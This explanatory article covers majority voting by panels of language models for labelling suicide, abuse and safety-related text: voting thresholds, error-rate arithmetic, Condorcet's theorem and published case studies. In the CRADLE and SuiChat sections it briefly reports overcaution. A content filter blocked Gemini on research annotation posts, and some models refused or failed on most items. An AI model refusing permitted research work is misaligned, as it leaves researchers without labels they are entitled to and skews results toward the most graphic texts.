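# Majority voting across several language models for labelling sensitive text: agreement measures and cautious tie-breaking

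## What does it mean to label sensitive text by a vote of language models?

Labelling by a vote of language models is a way to sort large collections of text without a person reading every item. A researcher writes definitions of the categories, sends each text separately to several large language models (programs such as GPT-5 or Claude that respond to written instructions with text), and keeps the answer that most of them return. Together, the models form a panel. Researchers and companies now use panels on text about suicide, abuse, hate and dangerous requests, and they often treat the winning answer as the truth about the text.

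### What the labels describe

Each project defines "sensitive text" in its own way. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a dataset Nvidia built for training safety filters, uses twelve main categories, including hate, suicide and self-harm, threats, illegal weapons and criminal planning. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower scheme that covers only people in crisis, and it uses Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, rape, domestic violence, sexual harassment and child abuse.

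The same text can receive different labels depending on what is being judged. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) separates the harmfulness of a post from the risk to its author. A quiet goodbye may break no platform rule and still call for an emergency response, while a post that passes on a method may endanger its readers but reveal little about its author. In Aegis2.0, human annotators had judged each conversation as a whole, so a dangerous request followed by a proper refusal could count as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked a panel of three models whether the AI system's reply itself was harmful.

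### Why people turn to models

Keyword lists are easy to use but miss too much. In *SuiChat-CN*, a collection of Chinese group chats about suicide, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 37.6% of the high-risk segments contained only indirect signals, such as homophones and metaphors. Keyword lists can just as easily flag harmless messages, such as one in which a participant who has lost a game writes of dying, so the labelling method has to take context into account.

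Human labelling is expensive, and clinicians to do it are scarce. Twelve annotators produced the 86,736 human judgments behind Aegis2.0. The labels for Krishnan and colleagues' 516 posts come almost entirely from one psychiatrist, with two others relabelling twenty posts as a check. Byun and colleagues had four mental health professionals label 1,020 posts, then gave another 4,287 to a panel of three models in place of what they call "costly human annotation".

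Reading the material may also harm the reader. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied one international and one American sample of content moderators, and found probable post-traumatic stress disorder in about 26% and probable depression in 42% to 49%. These figures do not apply directly to people who label datasets, some of whom were in the American comparison group, but annotators of suicide or abuse data read much the same kind of text. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace-safety agency, most labelling work takes place in low-paid regions such as East Africa, India and the Philippines.

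### From crowd workers to panels of models

Long before language models, dataset builders paid several people to label each item and kept the majority answer. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a statistical method for estimating each annotator's error rates. The reasoning behind majority voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and voters err independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter and approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) traces the appeal of model panels to this theorem but finds that language models fall far short of its independence condition.

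Today's model panels owe much to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, researchers commonly used one large model, GPT-4, to grade the output of other models. This was expensive, and graders tended to favour their own output. Verga and colleagues instead had three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) grade separately, then pooled the results. On one question-answering dataset, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run. On another dataset, however, Haiku alone scored 0.873 and the panel 0.867. None of these tests used sensitive text, where the right answer is often less clear than whether a reply contains a known fact.

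Ghosh and colleagues applied the idea to safety labels within a year. Their panel was less varied than the one Verga and colleagues had proposed, because two of its three models came from the same developer, Mistral.

### One post through the procedure

In a Reddit post from the CRADLE collection, the writer describes severe withdrawal after several changes of antidepressant. They say they moved back in with their parents for fear of self-harm and now have panic attacks when taking any pill. Does the post report a crisis?

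Byun and colleagues begin with a prompt that defines a crisis as a risk of immediate or serious harm and excludes distress without urgency. It allows fifteen labels: seven kinds of crisis, each marked as ongoing or past, and "no crisis". The definition of self-harm covers impulses as well as acts, and the labeller must leave doubtful cases unlabelled. The researchers then give some worked examples, which they chose because human annotators had disagreed about them.

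GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each receive the same task instructions and the same post. They are "independently prompted", meaning that no model receives another's answer. This prevents one model's answer from influencing another's, but it does not make their errors statistically independent, because the models can misread the same post in the same way.

Each model returns its labels in a fixed machine-readable format (JSON) so that a program can extract and compare them. For this post, GPT-5 and Claude both returned "self-harm (past)". Two matching answers out of three decide the vote, so this became the final label regardless of Gemini's answer. The clinicians had chosen "no crisis" because they saw a brief mention of fear in a long medical history, with no intent and no behaviour.

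A post can carry several labels, and each model votes for a whole set of labels. If all three models find ongoing self-harm but each adds something different about past abuse, there is no majority. Among the 600 test posts, the models agreed completely on 411 and split two to one on 163. All three differed on the other 26, and someone has to decide how to handle such ties.

Google's content filter blocked Gemini's answer on 14 of the 600 test posts, although the task was clearly research annotation. Gemini's share of exactly correct answers is 78.2% if those posts are excluded and 76.3% if they count as errors. When an answer is blocked, only two votes remain, and they can tie.

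Wang and colleagues, who used a panel of 17 models, gave refusals and unreadable answers a special code and left them out of the denominator:

share for the leading label = votes for that label ÷ number of usable answers

They accepted a label when this share reached two-thirds. With all 17 models answering, that takes 12 matching votes. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, gave no usable answer on roughly 65% of the items, and when both are missing, 10 votes are enough. The panel therefore varies from one text to the next. If filters tend to block the most graphic posts, fewer models vote on the posts where the risk may be highest. Kohli instead assigned an effectively random label to each unreadable answer. That does little damage when such answers make up less than 0.1% of the total, as they did there, but it would do severe damage at 65%.

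A different procedure, known as self-consistency, asks one model the same question several times and keeps its most frequent answer. Because the model generates text with some randomness, repetition can remove some of the chance errors of a single run, but it cannot remove errors the model makes consistently. A model that labels any mention of feared self-harm as self-harm will probably do so on most runs, so the majority answer will still be wrong. Using several different models helps because a model with different tendencies might not make the same mistake.

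### Gold labels, silver labels and four rates

The clinicians' "no crisis" is a gold label, which researchers take as true when they test a panel. The panel's "self-harm (past)" is a silver label, which models produce and a later user may treat as true. Published work does not always distinguish the two. *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (2025) uses the risk level with the most model votes as the "ground-truth label". Gold labels can also be wrong. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's reply was desirable.

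To define the error rates, suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts come from people truly at risk, so the *prevalence* of risk is 5%. A *flag* is any vote or final label that marks a text as unsafe or at risk. Suppose also that one model flags 80% of the at-risk posts and 10% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to a single model and to a panel.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
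|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly at risk | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Truly harmless | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of at-risk posts that the model flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The remaining 100 are misses. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never flagged anything would label 95% of the posts correctly, compared with 89.5% for the model.

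Precision depends heavily on prevalence. Research collections contain many at-risk posts because their makers search for them. In the CRADLE test set, 414 of 600 posts carry a crisis label, so a model that catches 80% of at-risk posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others would have a precision of about 95%. Such posts are much rarer in live traffic. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In 10,000 messages, the same model would catch four of the five at-risk ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.4%. Changing the number of votes a panel requires for a flag shifts both of its error rates, and at low prevalence even a small change in the false-alarm rate adds or removes many false alarms for each true case.

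### Three uses of the label

The harm that an error does depends on what happens to the label afterwards.

Some labels serve as the correct answers in a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare systems. If the labelling errors affected every system equally, the ranking would still be right, but the absolute scores would be wrong. For example, anyone who used the flags above to estimate how common risk is would report 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, relies partly on shared errors cancelling out when systems are compared. Several evaluator models assess the tested system's replies, and MLCommons combines their assessments in a way designed to let few unsafe replies pass as safe, even though this causes many false alarms. MLCommons keeps the combining rule secret, so it may not be a majority vote.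 Most grades compare the system with a reference system that the same evaluators have assessed, which removes much of the shared bias.

Errors do not always cancel. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for repairing the safety behaviour of fine-tuned models, uses the majority label of three judge models as its main label. For some of the models tested, scoring the same replies with a single judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss, or the reverse, so the choice of labeller can determine whether a method appears to work.

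Other labels become training data for a new filter. In the example, 950 of the 1,350 posts given to the filter as cases of risk would be harmless. The filter may then repeat the panel's mistakes on new texts, particularly if the mistakes follow a pattern, since scattered mistakes tend to average out over many examples. Silver labels can still be the better choice when the human labels were made for a different task. Ghosh and colleagues found that their filter judged replies substantially better when trained on the panel's labels for replies than when trained on human labels for whole conversations.

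The label can also trigger a response to a particular person in real time. Krishnan and colleagues warn that a platform that treats every disclosure as an emergency exhausts crisis services and subjects people in milder distress to needless escalation, while one that responds too weakly may fail someone in imminent danger. They also cite a California statute, in force since January 2026, that requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal thinking by evidence-based methods and to refer anyone who expresses it to a crisis service.

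People can review flags raised in live use before anyone acts on them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes automated monitoring that picks out conversations suggesting a serious risk of self-harm. Trained reviewers then decide whether to notify a person the user has named in advance. OpenAI does not say that the monitoring uses a panel. Human review can catch false alarms, but it takes reviewers' time, since seven of every ten flagged posts in the example would be harmless. It also would not catch the 100 missed posts, because reviewers would never see them.

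## How does the number of votes required change misses and false alarms?

To combine the models' votes into one label, the researcher must decide how many flags are enough. When the only answers are "unsafe" and "safe", the simplest rules flag the text if at least m of the k models flag it. The "any-flag" rule sets m = 1, a majority rule sets m just above half of k, a supermajority rule sets it higher (at two-thirds of k, for example), and unanimity requires m = k.

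Raising m, the number of votes required to flag a post, can remove flags but never add them, because every post with at least three votes also has at least two. The flags removed may be right or wrong, so sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each fall or stay the same, however the models' errors are related. Predicting how far each rate falls requires knowing more about those errors.

Doctors face the same choice when they repeat a diagnostic test. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the older medical names for two of the rules. "Believe the positive" means one positive result is enough, and "believe the negative" means every result must be positive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a study in Santiago, Chile, used "believe the positive" with four tests, and one in Vienna used "believe the negative" with three.

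A "unanimous" rule can require every model to agree before a text is accepted or before it is flagged. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the first kind. They drew panels of one to six reviewers from a pool of six models and had them review 492 database queries written by the same six models. A panel accepted a query only if every reviewer called it correct, so one objection was enough to reject it, as in an any-flag rule. Some single reviewers accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more of the correct ones. Requiring every model to object before a text is flagged has the opposite effect, with more misses and fewer false alarms.

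### From one model's rates to the panel's

Suppose that each model has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f. Suppose also that the models err independently on at-risk posts, and likewise on harmless ones. The panel's two rates are then sums of binomial probabilities:

panel sensitivity = Σ C(k, j) × sʲ × (1 − s)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to k

panel false-alarm rate = Σ C(k, j) × fʲ × (1 − f)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to k

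Here j is the number of models that flag the post, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k models. For example, under a two-of-three rule with models that each catch 80% of at-risk posts, exactly two models can flag a post in three ways, each with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. All three flag it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The panel's sensitivity is therefore 3 × 0.128 + 0.512 = 0.896. The sum simplifies to 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ for the any-flag rule and sᵏ for unanimity.

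If the models have different error rates, one has to calculate the probability of each combination of votes separately and add them up. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, did this for six models that judged items from six safety datasets, where the panel flagged an item if at least four models did. On average, a single model wrongly flagged 36.4% of the benign items. With independent errors, the panel would have wrongly flagged 8.6%, but it actually flagged 21.6% because the models tended to make mistakes on the same items. The formula assumes independent errors, so real panels can do much worse than it predicts.

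### Three models and 10,000 posts

Consider again the 10,000 posts of which 500 come from people at risk, and the invented model that flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Let three such models vote, with independent errors. The posts then divide by the number of flags they receive:

| Flags received | At-risk posts | Harmless posts | Share truly at risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 6,925 | 0.06% |
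| 1 | 48 | 2,309 | 2% |
| 2 | 192 | 256 | 43% |
| 3 | 256 | 10 | 96% |

To choose m is to draw a line across this table and flag everything below it.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | At-risk posts caught | At-risk posts missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One model | 0.800 | 0.100 | 400 | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| Any-flag (1 of 3) | 0.992 | 0.271 | 496 | 4 | 2,575 | 16% |
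| Majority (2 of 3) | 0.896 | 0.028 | 448 | 52 | 266 | 63% |
| Unanimity (3 of 3) | 0.512 | 0.001 | 256 | 244 | 10 | 96% |

The majority rule halves the single model's misses and removes almost three-quarters of its false alarms, because one model's stray vote, in either direction, no longer decides the label. Any-flag and unanimity each reduce one type of error but increase the other. The majority rule can also improve on both with real models. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a majority of three models found more of the violating content than single models did and raised fewer false alarms.

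Moving from any-flag to majority avoids far more false alarms per missed post than moving from majority to unanimity. The first change adds 48 missed at-risk posts and removes 2,309 false alarms, about 48 for each additional miss. The second adds 192 missed at-risk posts and removes 256 false alarms, or 1.3 for each additional miss.

Unanimity nevertheless makes the fewest mistakes overall, with 254 against 318 for the majority rule. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule minimises the number of errors when voters are independent and equally accurate and the two classes are equally common. In the example, harmless posts outnumber at-risk posts by 19 to 1, so a post with exactly two flags is still more likely to be harmless. A researcher who minimised the error count would choose unanimity and miss almost half the people at risk, which makes sense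 only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

The imbalance is even greater in live traffic, where OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% implies five at-risk messages in every 10,000. The majority rule would catch four or five of them but raise about 280 false alarms, for a precision of 1.6%. Requiring unanimity would cut the false alarms to about ten and raise precision to 20%, but it would catch only two or three of the five. For this reason, *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* concludes that adding tests is appealing under an all-positive rule when disease is rare, and under an any-positive rule when it is common.

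A larger panel offers more places to draw the line. With five of the same models, the rules between the extremes give these rates:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 of 5 | 0.993 | 0.081 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.942 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.737 | 0.0005 |

Requiring two flags from five models catches slightly more at-risk posts than acting on any flag from three, and raises less than a third as many false alarms. A team that most wants to avoid misses may therefore do better to add models and require two flags than to act on every flag, provided the new models do not make the same mistakes as the old ones.

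The rule also affects the number of model calls needed. Under unanimity, a program can query the models in turn and stop at the first "safe" vote, because the post can no longer receive a flag. Stopping early changes neither error rate, as Böttcher and colleagues point out for medical tests. In the example, it reduces the number of calls from 30,000 to about 11,800. Under any-flag, the program can stop early only when a model flags the post. Most posts never receive a flag, so the program still needs about 26,400 calls.

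### Condorcet's theorem, applied to each kind of post

By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that two conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists them: every voter has the same probability of being correct, above one half, and each voter's correctness is statistically independent of the others'.

When a risk is rare, a model's overall accuracy can be a misleading test of the first condition. Suppose each model flags 40% of at-risk posts and 2% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 5%, each labels 95% of all posts correctly, which seems far better than the theorem requires. Yet a majority of three such models catches only 35% of the at-risk posts, and a majority of nine catches 27%, so adding voters makes the panel worse at finding the posts it is meant to find.

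The encyclopedia gives a version of the theorem that avoids this problem. Each juror must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent, and the votes must be independent within each of those two situations. For a panel of models, the two accuracy requirements are a sensitivity above 0.5 and a false-alarm rate below 0.5. The models in the main example meet both, and a majority vote of seven of them would have a sensitivity of 0.967 and a false-alarm rate of 0.003.

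The theorem's reasoning also shows how to choose the required share of votes when a majority fails. As a panel of independent models grows, the share that flags an at-risk post approaches s, and the share that flags a harmless post approaches f. Any required share between f and s will therefore separate the two kinds of post if the panel is large enough. A majority works in the main example because one half lies between 0.1 and 0.8, but it fails for the cautious models, whose rates are 0.02 and 0.4. Models that rarely flag anything can still form a good panel if few votes are required. With nine cautious models, requiring two flags catches 93% of at-risk posts and wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless ones.

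Rules that require a fixed number of votes instead of a share behave differently as the panel grows. With seven models from the main example, any-flag wrongly flags 52% of harmless posts, while unanimity catches 21% of at-risk ones. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) gives a related result for strategic jurors, who adjust how much evidence they demand to suit the voting rule. Their decisions become reliably correct in large juries if the numbers of votes needed to convict and to acquit both keep growing, whereas unanimity needs a further condition on the evidence. A model that receives only the text and the instructions cannot make this adjustment, because its input does not include how many other votes a flag will need.

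### Several categories and ordered risk levels

Many schemes have more than two labels, so it's possible that none of them might win more than half the votes. Plurality voting picks the label with the most votes. According to the encyclopedia, List and Goodin showed in 2001 that a version of Condorcet's theorem still holds under plurality voting if each voter chooses the correct label more often than any single wrong one, even if that is less than half the time.

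Plurality voting can hide agreement that a text describes a crisis. Suppose that two of five models choose "no crisis" and the others choose "self-harm", "suicidal thoughts" and "domestic violence". "No crisis" wins with two votes, although three of the five models chose a crisis label. The remedy is to first count how many models chose any crisis label, then apply an m-of-k rule to that count, and then vote on the type of crisis.

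Plurality voting does not account for the order of risk levels. If five models label a text none, none, low, moderate and high, the plurality label is "none", but the median, or middle vote in order of risk, is "low". Taking the median is equivalent to holding a majority vote at every boundary of the scale. Here, three of the five votes are "low" or higher, but only two are "moderate" or higher. Taking the second-highest vote instead makes the rule more sensitive, because it requires only two of the five votes at each boundary. In this example, it gives "moderate".

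The median can underrate posts at the top of the scale. The encyclopedia describes Morreau's (2021) theorem that the median of independent grades becomes reliable if the voters are not too biased. The gap between their chances of rating too high and too low must be smaller than their chance of being exactly right. When the true level is the highest one, every error is an underestimate, so each voter must be exactly right more than half the time. Suppose that 45% of models recognise a high-risk post as high, 40% call it moderate and 15% go lower. A large panel will usually label the post "high" by plurality and "moderate" by median. The median makes smaller errors on average, but here its errors fall on the most urgent posts. Pooling ordered ratings may not help at all. Krishnan and colleagues tested it on suicide risk, and their results weaken the expectation that simple aggregation measures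 severity better.

### A veto for four models out of fourteen

Most of this work uses majority voting by default, so direct comparisons with other thresholds are valuable. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports one, though its task is very different from labelling text about suicide or abuse. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

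If an "invalid" verdict counts as a flag, these models resemble the cautious ones above. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With sensitivity that far below one half, majority voting was unlikely to help much, and it caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues let any four of the 14 models veto a "valid" verdict, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

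All of this gain comes from the voting rule, because the models and their verdicts stayed the same and only the threshold changed. But Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose a threshold of four, so a team without such labels would not know where to set the veto, and the best threshold for new material might differ. The result is also modest in absolute terms. More than two-thirds of the invalid feedback still passed, and if 7.5% of the feedback were invalid, only a little over a third of the vetoed items would be invalid.

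A lower threshold would not have solved the problem either. More than a quarter of the invalid items were missed by all 14 models, so no voting rule could have caught them. All 14 models gave the right verdict on only about 58% of the valid feedback, so any-flag could have rejected up to 42% of it. Changing the threshold also mattered less than the binomial formula would suggest. If 14 models each caught 25% of invalid items independently, the majority rule would catch about 4% and the four-vote veto about 48%. The observed figures are much closer together because the models largely caught the same items.

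Missing votes also matter, because rejecting feedback on four "invalid" votes is the same as requiring eleven "valid" votes only when all 14 models answer. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, mostly because a model had not returned its answer in the required format. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes, so a missing vote counted against the feedback. The veto counted only explicit "invalid" votes, so missing votes hardly affected it. Jain and colleagues also used each rule to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid. The majority rule's largest error was 14.8 percentage points, which fell to 4.8 after they repaired most of the missing verdicts. With the repaired data, the veto's largest error was 2.8 points.

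### Unanimous runs of one model

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its automated evaluators raised so many false alarms that analysts could not find the failures worth fixing. Each evaluator checks samples of the products' output for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or a factual error.

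The team introduced what it calls a panel, which is one model judging the same output up to five times. An output fails only if every run fails it, so the program stops at the first pass. The team also rewrote the evaluators' instructions so that doubtful cases would pass, and chose a different judge model for some evaluators. After these changes, the number of flags on 2,482 artificial test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, and precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new system also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of deliberately severe failures.

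Most of the improvement came from changes other than voting, and Rohlfs and colleagues identify the rewritten instructions as the main cause. When they kept the instructions fixed for three evaluators and required three unanimous runs instead of a single run, flags fell by about 40% on average. The same reduction across all 4,002 original flags would leave about 2,400, so precision would be only 1% even if all 24 correct flags remained. Five of the 21 evaluators ended up with a single run and therefore no vote. One of these, which checks whether the language suits the student's grade, went from flagging 11.28% of the test cases to flagging none.

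The number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43, which a stricter voting rule cannot explain, because requiring more votes only removes flags. Part of the rise may come from a change in checking, since people reviewed all 88 later flags by hand but relied partly on fixed rules for the earlier 4,002. The 40% reduction is small for three runs. If a single run wrongly fails an output 10% of the time and the runs err independently, all three will fail it only 0.1% of the time, a 99% reduction. The actual reduction was smaller because repeated runs of the same model mostly gave the same verdict.

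The perfect score on severe failures is weak evidence about borderline cases, where unanimity is most likely to lose true positives. The team built the test set from unambiguous failures, dropped any case that reviewers found borderline, and required each evaluator for the most serious failures to catch all of its cases before deployment. The evidence is limited even for obvious failures, because the samples are small. The student-safety evaluator caught 79 out of 79 cases, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 95.4%, and the smallest set had only 12 cases.

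In one test case, a student mentions in the middle of a conversation about schoolwork that they wrote a note the night before and haven't done anything with it yet, and the AI's reply ignores this. The team rejected the candidate configurations that passed this reply as too lenient. The team's unanimous rule serves an offline queue that helps analysts decide what to change in the product, while a separate system moderates live conversations. Outputs on which the runs disagree stay on record at lower priority. Rohlfs and colleagues write that the same trade-off would be inappropriate for front-line moderation.

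## Does a vote label sensitive text better than one good model?

A panel of three models needs three calls for every text, so its vote should label more accurately than the single model a team would otherwise have used. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that process sound and video, the majority vote of five judge models matched the consensus of three human annotators on 89.6% of harmfulness labels. That figure shows a gain from voting only if every judge scored lower on its own. Beating the panel members' average score is an easier standard, because the average includes models the team would not have chosen.

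A three-model panel departs from its best member only when the other two outvote it. Sometimes they replace a wrong answer with a right one and sometimes they do the opposite, and the panel's lead is the first count minus the second. Suppose there are two labels, the best model is right with probability p, the other two are each right with probability q, and all three err independently. The other two then correct the best model with probability (1 − p) × q² and spoil its right answer with probability p × (1 − q)². The vote beats the best model only if

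q ÷ (1 − q) > √(p ÷ (1 − p))

If the best model is right 90% of the time, its odds of being right are 9 to 1, so the other two need odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%, for a majority vote to beat it. The vote is right 92.8% of the time if the other two are each 80% accurate, but only 86.8% if they are each 70% accurate. If those two tend to make the same mistakes as each other, they must be more accurate still.

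### Three strong models on 600 crisis posts

Byun and colleagues tested a panel made up entirely of strong models on Reddit posts from forums devoted to particular crises and from general ones about depression, loneliness and mental health. The labels depend on what a post describes, whichever forum it came from. The seven crisis types include two forms of suicidal thinking. "Active" means the writer mentions a method, an intention or a preparation, and "passive" means a wish to be dead without any of these.

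Two clinicians independently labelled three early rounds of 60 posts each and revised the guidelines after discussing their disagreements. After that, one clinician labelled each post and a senior psychologist reviewed the ambiguous ones, so the gold label for a typical post is one specialist's judgement.

The voting panel consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude's answer used when all three differed. The main score is exact match, which requires the whole set of labels to be right, including whether each crisis is ongoing or past. The panel scored 84.5%, compared with 82.2% for Claude, its best member, and an average of 80.7% across the three models.

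The panel scored higher than each individual model on exact match, macro F1 and macro recall. Macro F1 combines precision and sensitivity for each label and then averages over the labels, while macro recall is the average sensitivity over the 15 labels. The best individual model was Claude on exact match, GPT-5 on macro F1 and Gemini on macro recall. The panel's macro recall was 0.916, compared with 0.906 for Gemini.

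Many teams need only a flag, so it also matters how often each labeller gave a crisis post no crisis label, or a harmless post a crisis label. These counts follow from the precision and recall that Byun and colleagues give for "no crisis":

| Labeller | Exact match | Crisis posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panel | 84.5% | 4 of 414 | 26 of 186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 10 of 414 | 28 of 186 |
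| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 11 of 414 | 23 of 186 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered posts only | 78.2% | 3 of 401 | 33 of 185 |

The panel missed fewer than half as many crisis posts as Claude or GPT-5 did, though GPT-5 raised slightly fewer false alarms than the panel. Gemini missed only three of the crisis posts it answered, but it flagged more harmless posts than any other model. Google's filter blocked 14 posts, 13 of which were crisis posts. The three models performed about equally well overall but tended to make different errors, so the vote could remove many of Gemini's false alarms, and Gemini's votes helped recover posts that one of the others had missed.

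The panel had the highest F1 on seven of the 15 labels, tied with its best member on two and fell behind on six. Among the common labels, it did worst on past child abuse, which it applied to 49 posts, 21 of them wrongly. The clinicians required an adult perpetrator for this label, so they labelled an incident between a seven-year-old and a boy of 11 or 12 as sexual harassment. The definition in the models' prompt covers sexual or physical abuse of anyone under 18, with no condition on the perpetrator's age, and voting cannot correct a mistake that every model makes because of the same instruction.

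### A lead of fourteen posts

The panel had 507 exact matches on 600 posts (84.5%), and Claude had 493 (82.2%). The usual 95% confidence intervals are about 81.6% to 87.4% for the panel and 79.1% to 85.2% for Claude. They overlap widely, so the panel's lead looks like noise.

That comparison is too pessimistic, because the panel and Claude labelled the same posts and agreed on most of them. A paired test, such as McNemar's, counts only the posts that just one of the two labelled correctly. If GPT-5 and Gemini outvoted Claude rightly on 28 posts and wrongly on 14, a lead this large would arise by chance just under 5% of the time. With 34 posts and 20, the figure would be about 8%.

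The published totals give only the difference between these two counts, but they allow a rough estimate. The models split two to one on 163 posts. If each model was the odd one out equally often, GPT-5 and Gemini outvoted Claude on about 54 posts. The true number is probably lower, since Gemini was the weakest model and so the most likely to disagree with the other two, and on some of those posts both answers were wrong. The lead in exact match is therefore probably more than sampling error, but not by much.

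The panel's lead in macro recall is much less secure. Each of the 15 labels counts equally, and one of them, past passive suicidal thoughts, applies to only four test posts. Missing one more of those four would have lowered the panel's score by 0.017, more than its lead over Gemini. However, Gemini's score excludes the 14 blocked posts, and it fell to 0.872 when Byun and colleagues counted those posts as errors.

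A psychologist re-examined 131 of the 600 gold labels because they differed from the answers of both GPT and Claude, and either kept or revised each one. This review could raise the two models' scores but not lower them, because a clinician's mistake that matched either model's answer was not re-examined.

The effect was probably large. Claude was wrong on 107 posts in the final scoring. If the answers that triggered the review were the ones later scored, Claude was wrong on at most 107 of the 131 disputed posts, so the psychologist must have changed at least 24 labels to match Claude's answers. Those 24 labels account for four percentage points of Claude's score. The revised labels may well be more accurate, but a fair test would also have required re-examining posts on which the models and the clinician agreed.

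The review does less to explain the panel's lead over Claude. Where GPT and Claude agreed, the panel gave the same answer, so a revision in favour of that answer raised both scores equally. The lead could grow only where the two models disagreed and both Gemini and the psychologist chose GPT's answer. The review is more likely to have inflated both scores and their lead over models that had no part in choosing which labels to check.

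### Panels with unequal members

The case for voting is weaker when one model is much better or worse than the rest. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, combined five OpenAI models, including the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o Mini. The models rated 125 artificial journal entries as showing no, low, moderate or high risk of suicidal thinking. The study treated five clinicians' consensus ratings of the same entries as the correct answers.

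The panel's rating matched the clinicians' exactly on 65.6% of the entries, but the two agreed on 92% about whether to intervene, which a rating of moderate or high called for. The clinicians rated 55 entries as "no" risk and the panel rated only 31 that way, so a large share of the disagreement was between "no" and "low", which did not affect the decision. The clinicians also found it hard to agree on exact ratings, and their exact agreement with each other was 56%.

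On the decision to intervene, the panel and GPT-4o Mini alone both had a sensitivity of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. On the 42 entries the clinicians were least confident about, the panel was right 83% of the time, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were each right 86% of the time, a difference of one entry. At the prices Holley and colleagues used, running all five models cost about 180 times as much as running GPT-4o Mini.

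The vote did reduce the effect of the panel's worst model. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 53% of the entries that needed no intervention, while the other four models flagged 8% to 13%. The average false-alarm rate across the five models was about 19%, compared with 9% for the vote. But a team that had tested the models would have left GPT-3.5 Turbo out.

The comparison may have favoured GPT-4o Mini, because it wrote the journal entries that it then rated. Clinicians chose entries that seemed "passably human", but real journals may be vaguer or rely on details from earlier entries. All five voters came from one developer, so the study did not test whether a more varied panel would have found something that GPT-4o Mini missed.

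Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, combined GPT-4o-mini with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, or trained it further, on mental-health posts. The support vector machine used the frequencies of words and word pairs. Two models cannot form a majority when they disagree, so the researchers took a weighted sum of the models' scores for each category, with 60% of the weight on the support vector machine.

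The data were 60,889 posts from Reddit and Twitter in nine categories, including depression, suicidal ideation and a "normal" baseline. The reference labels came from the forum where a post appeared or a condition its author claimed to have, with no clinical assessment. A classifier can score well on such labels by learning how each forum's members write.

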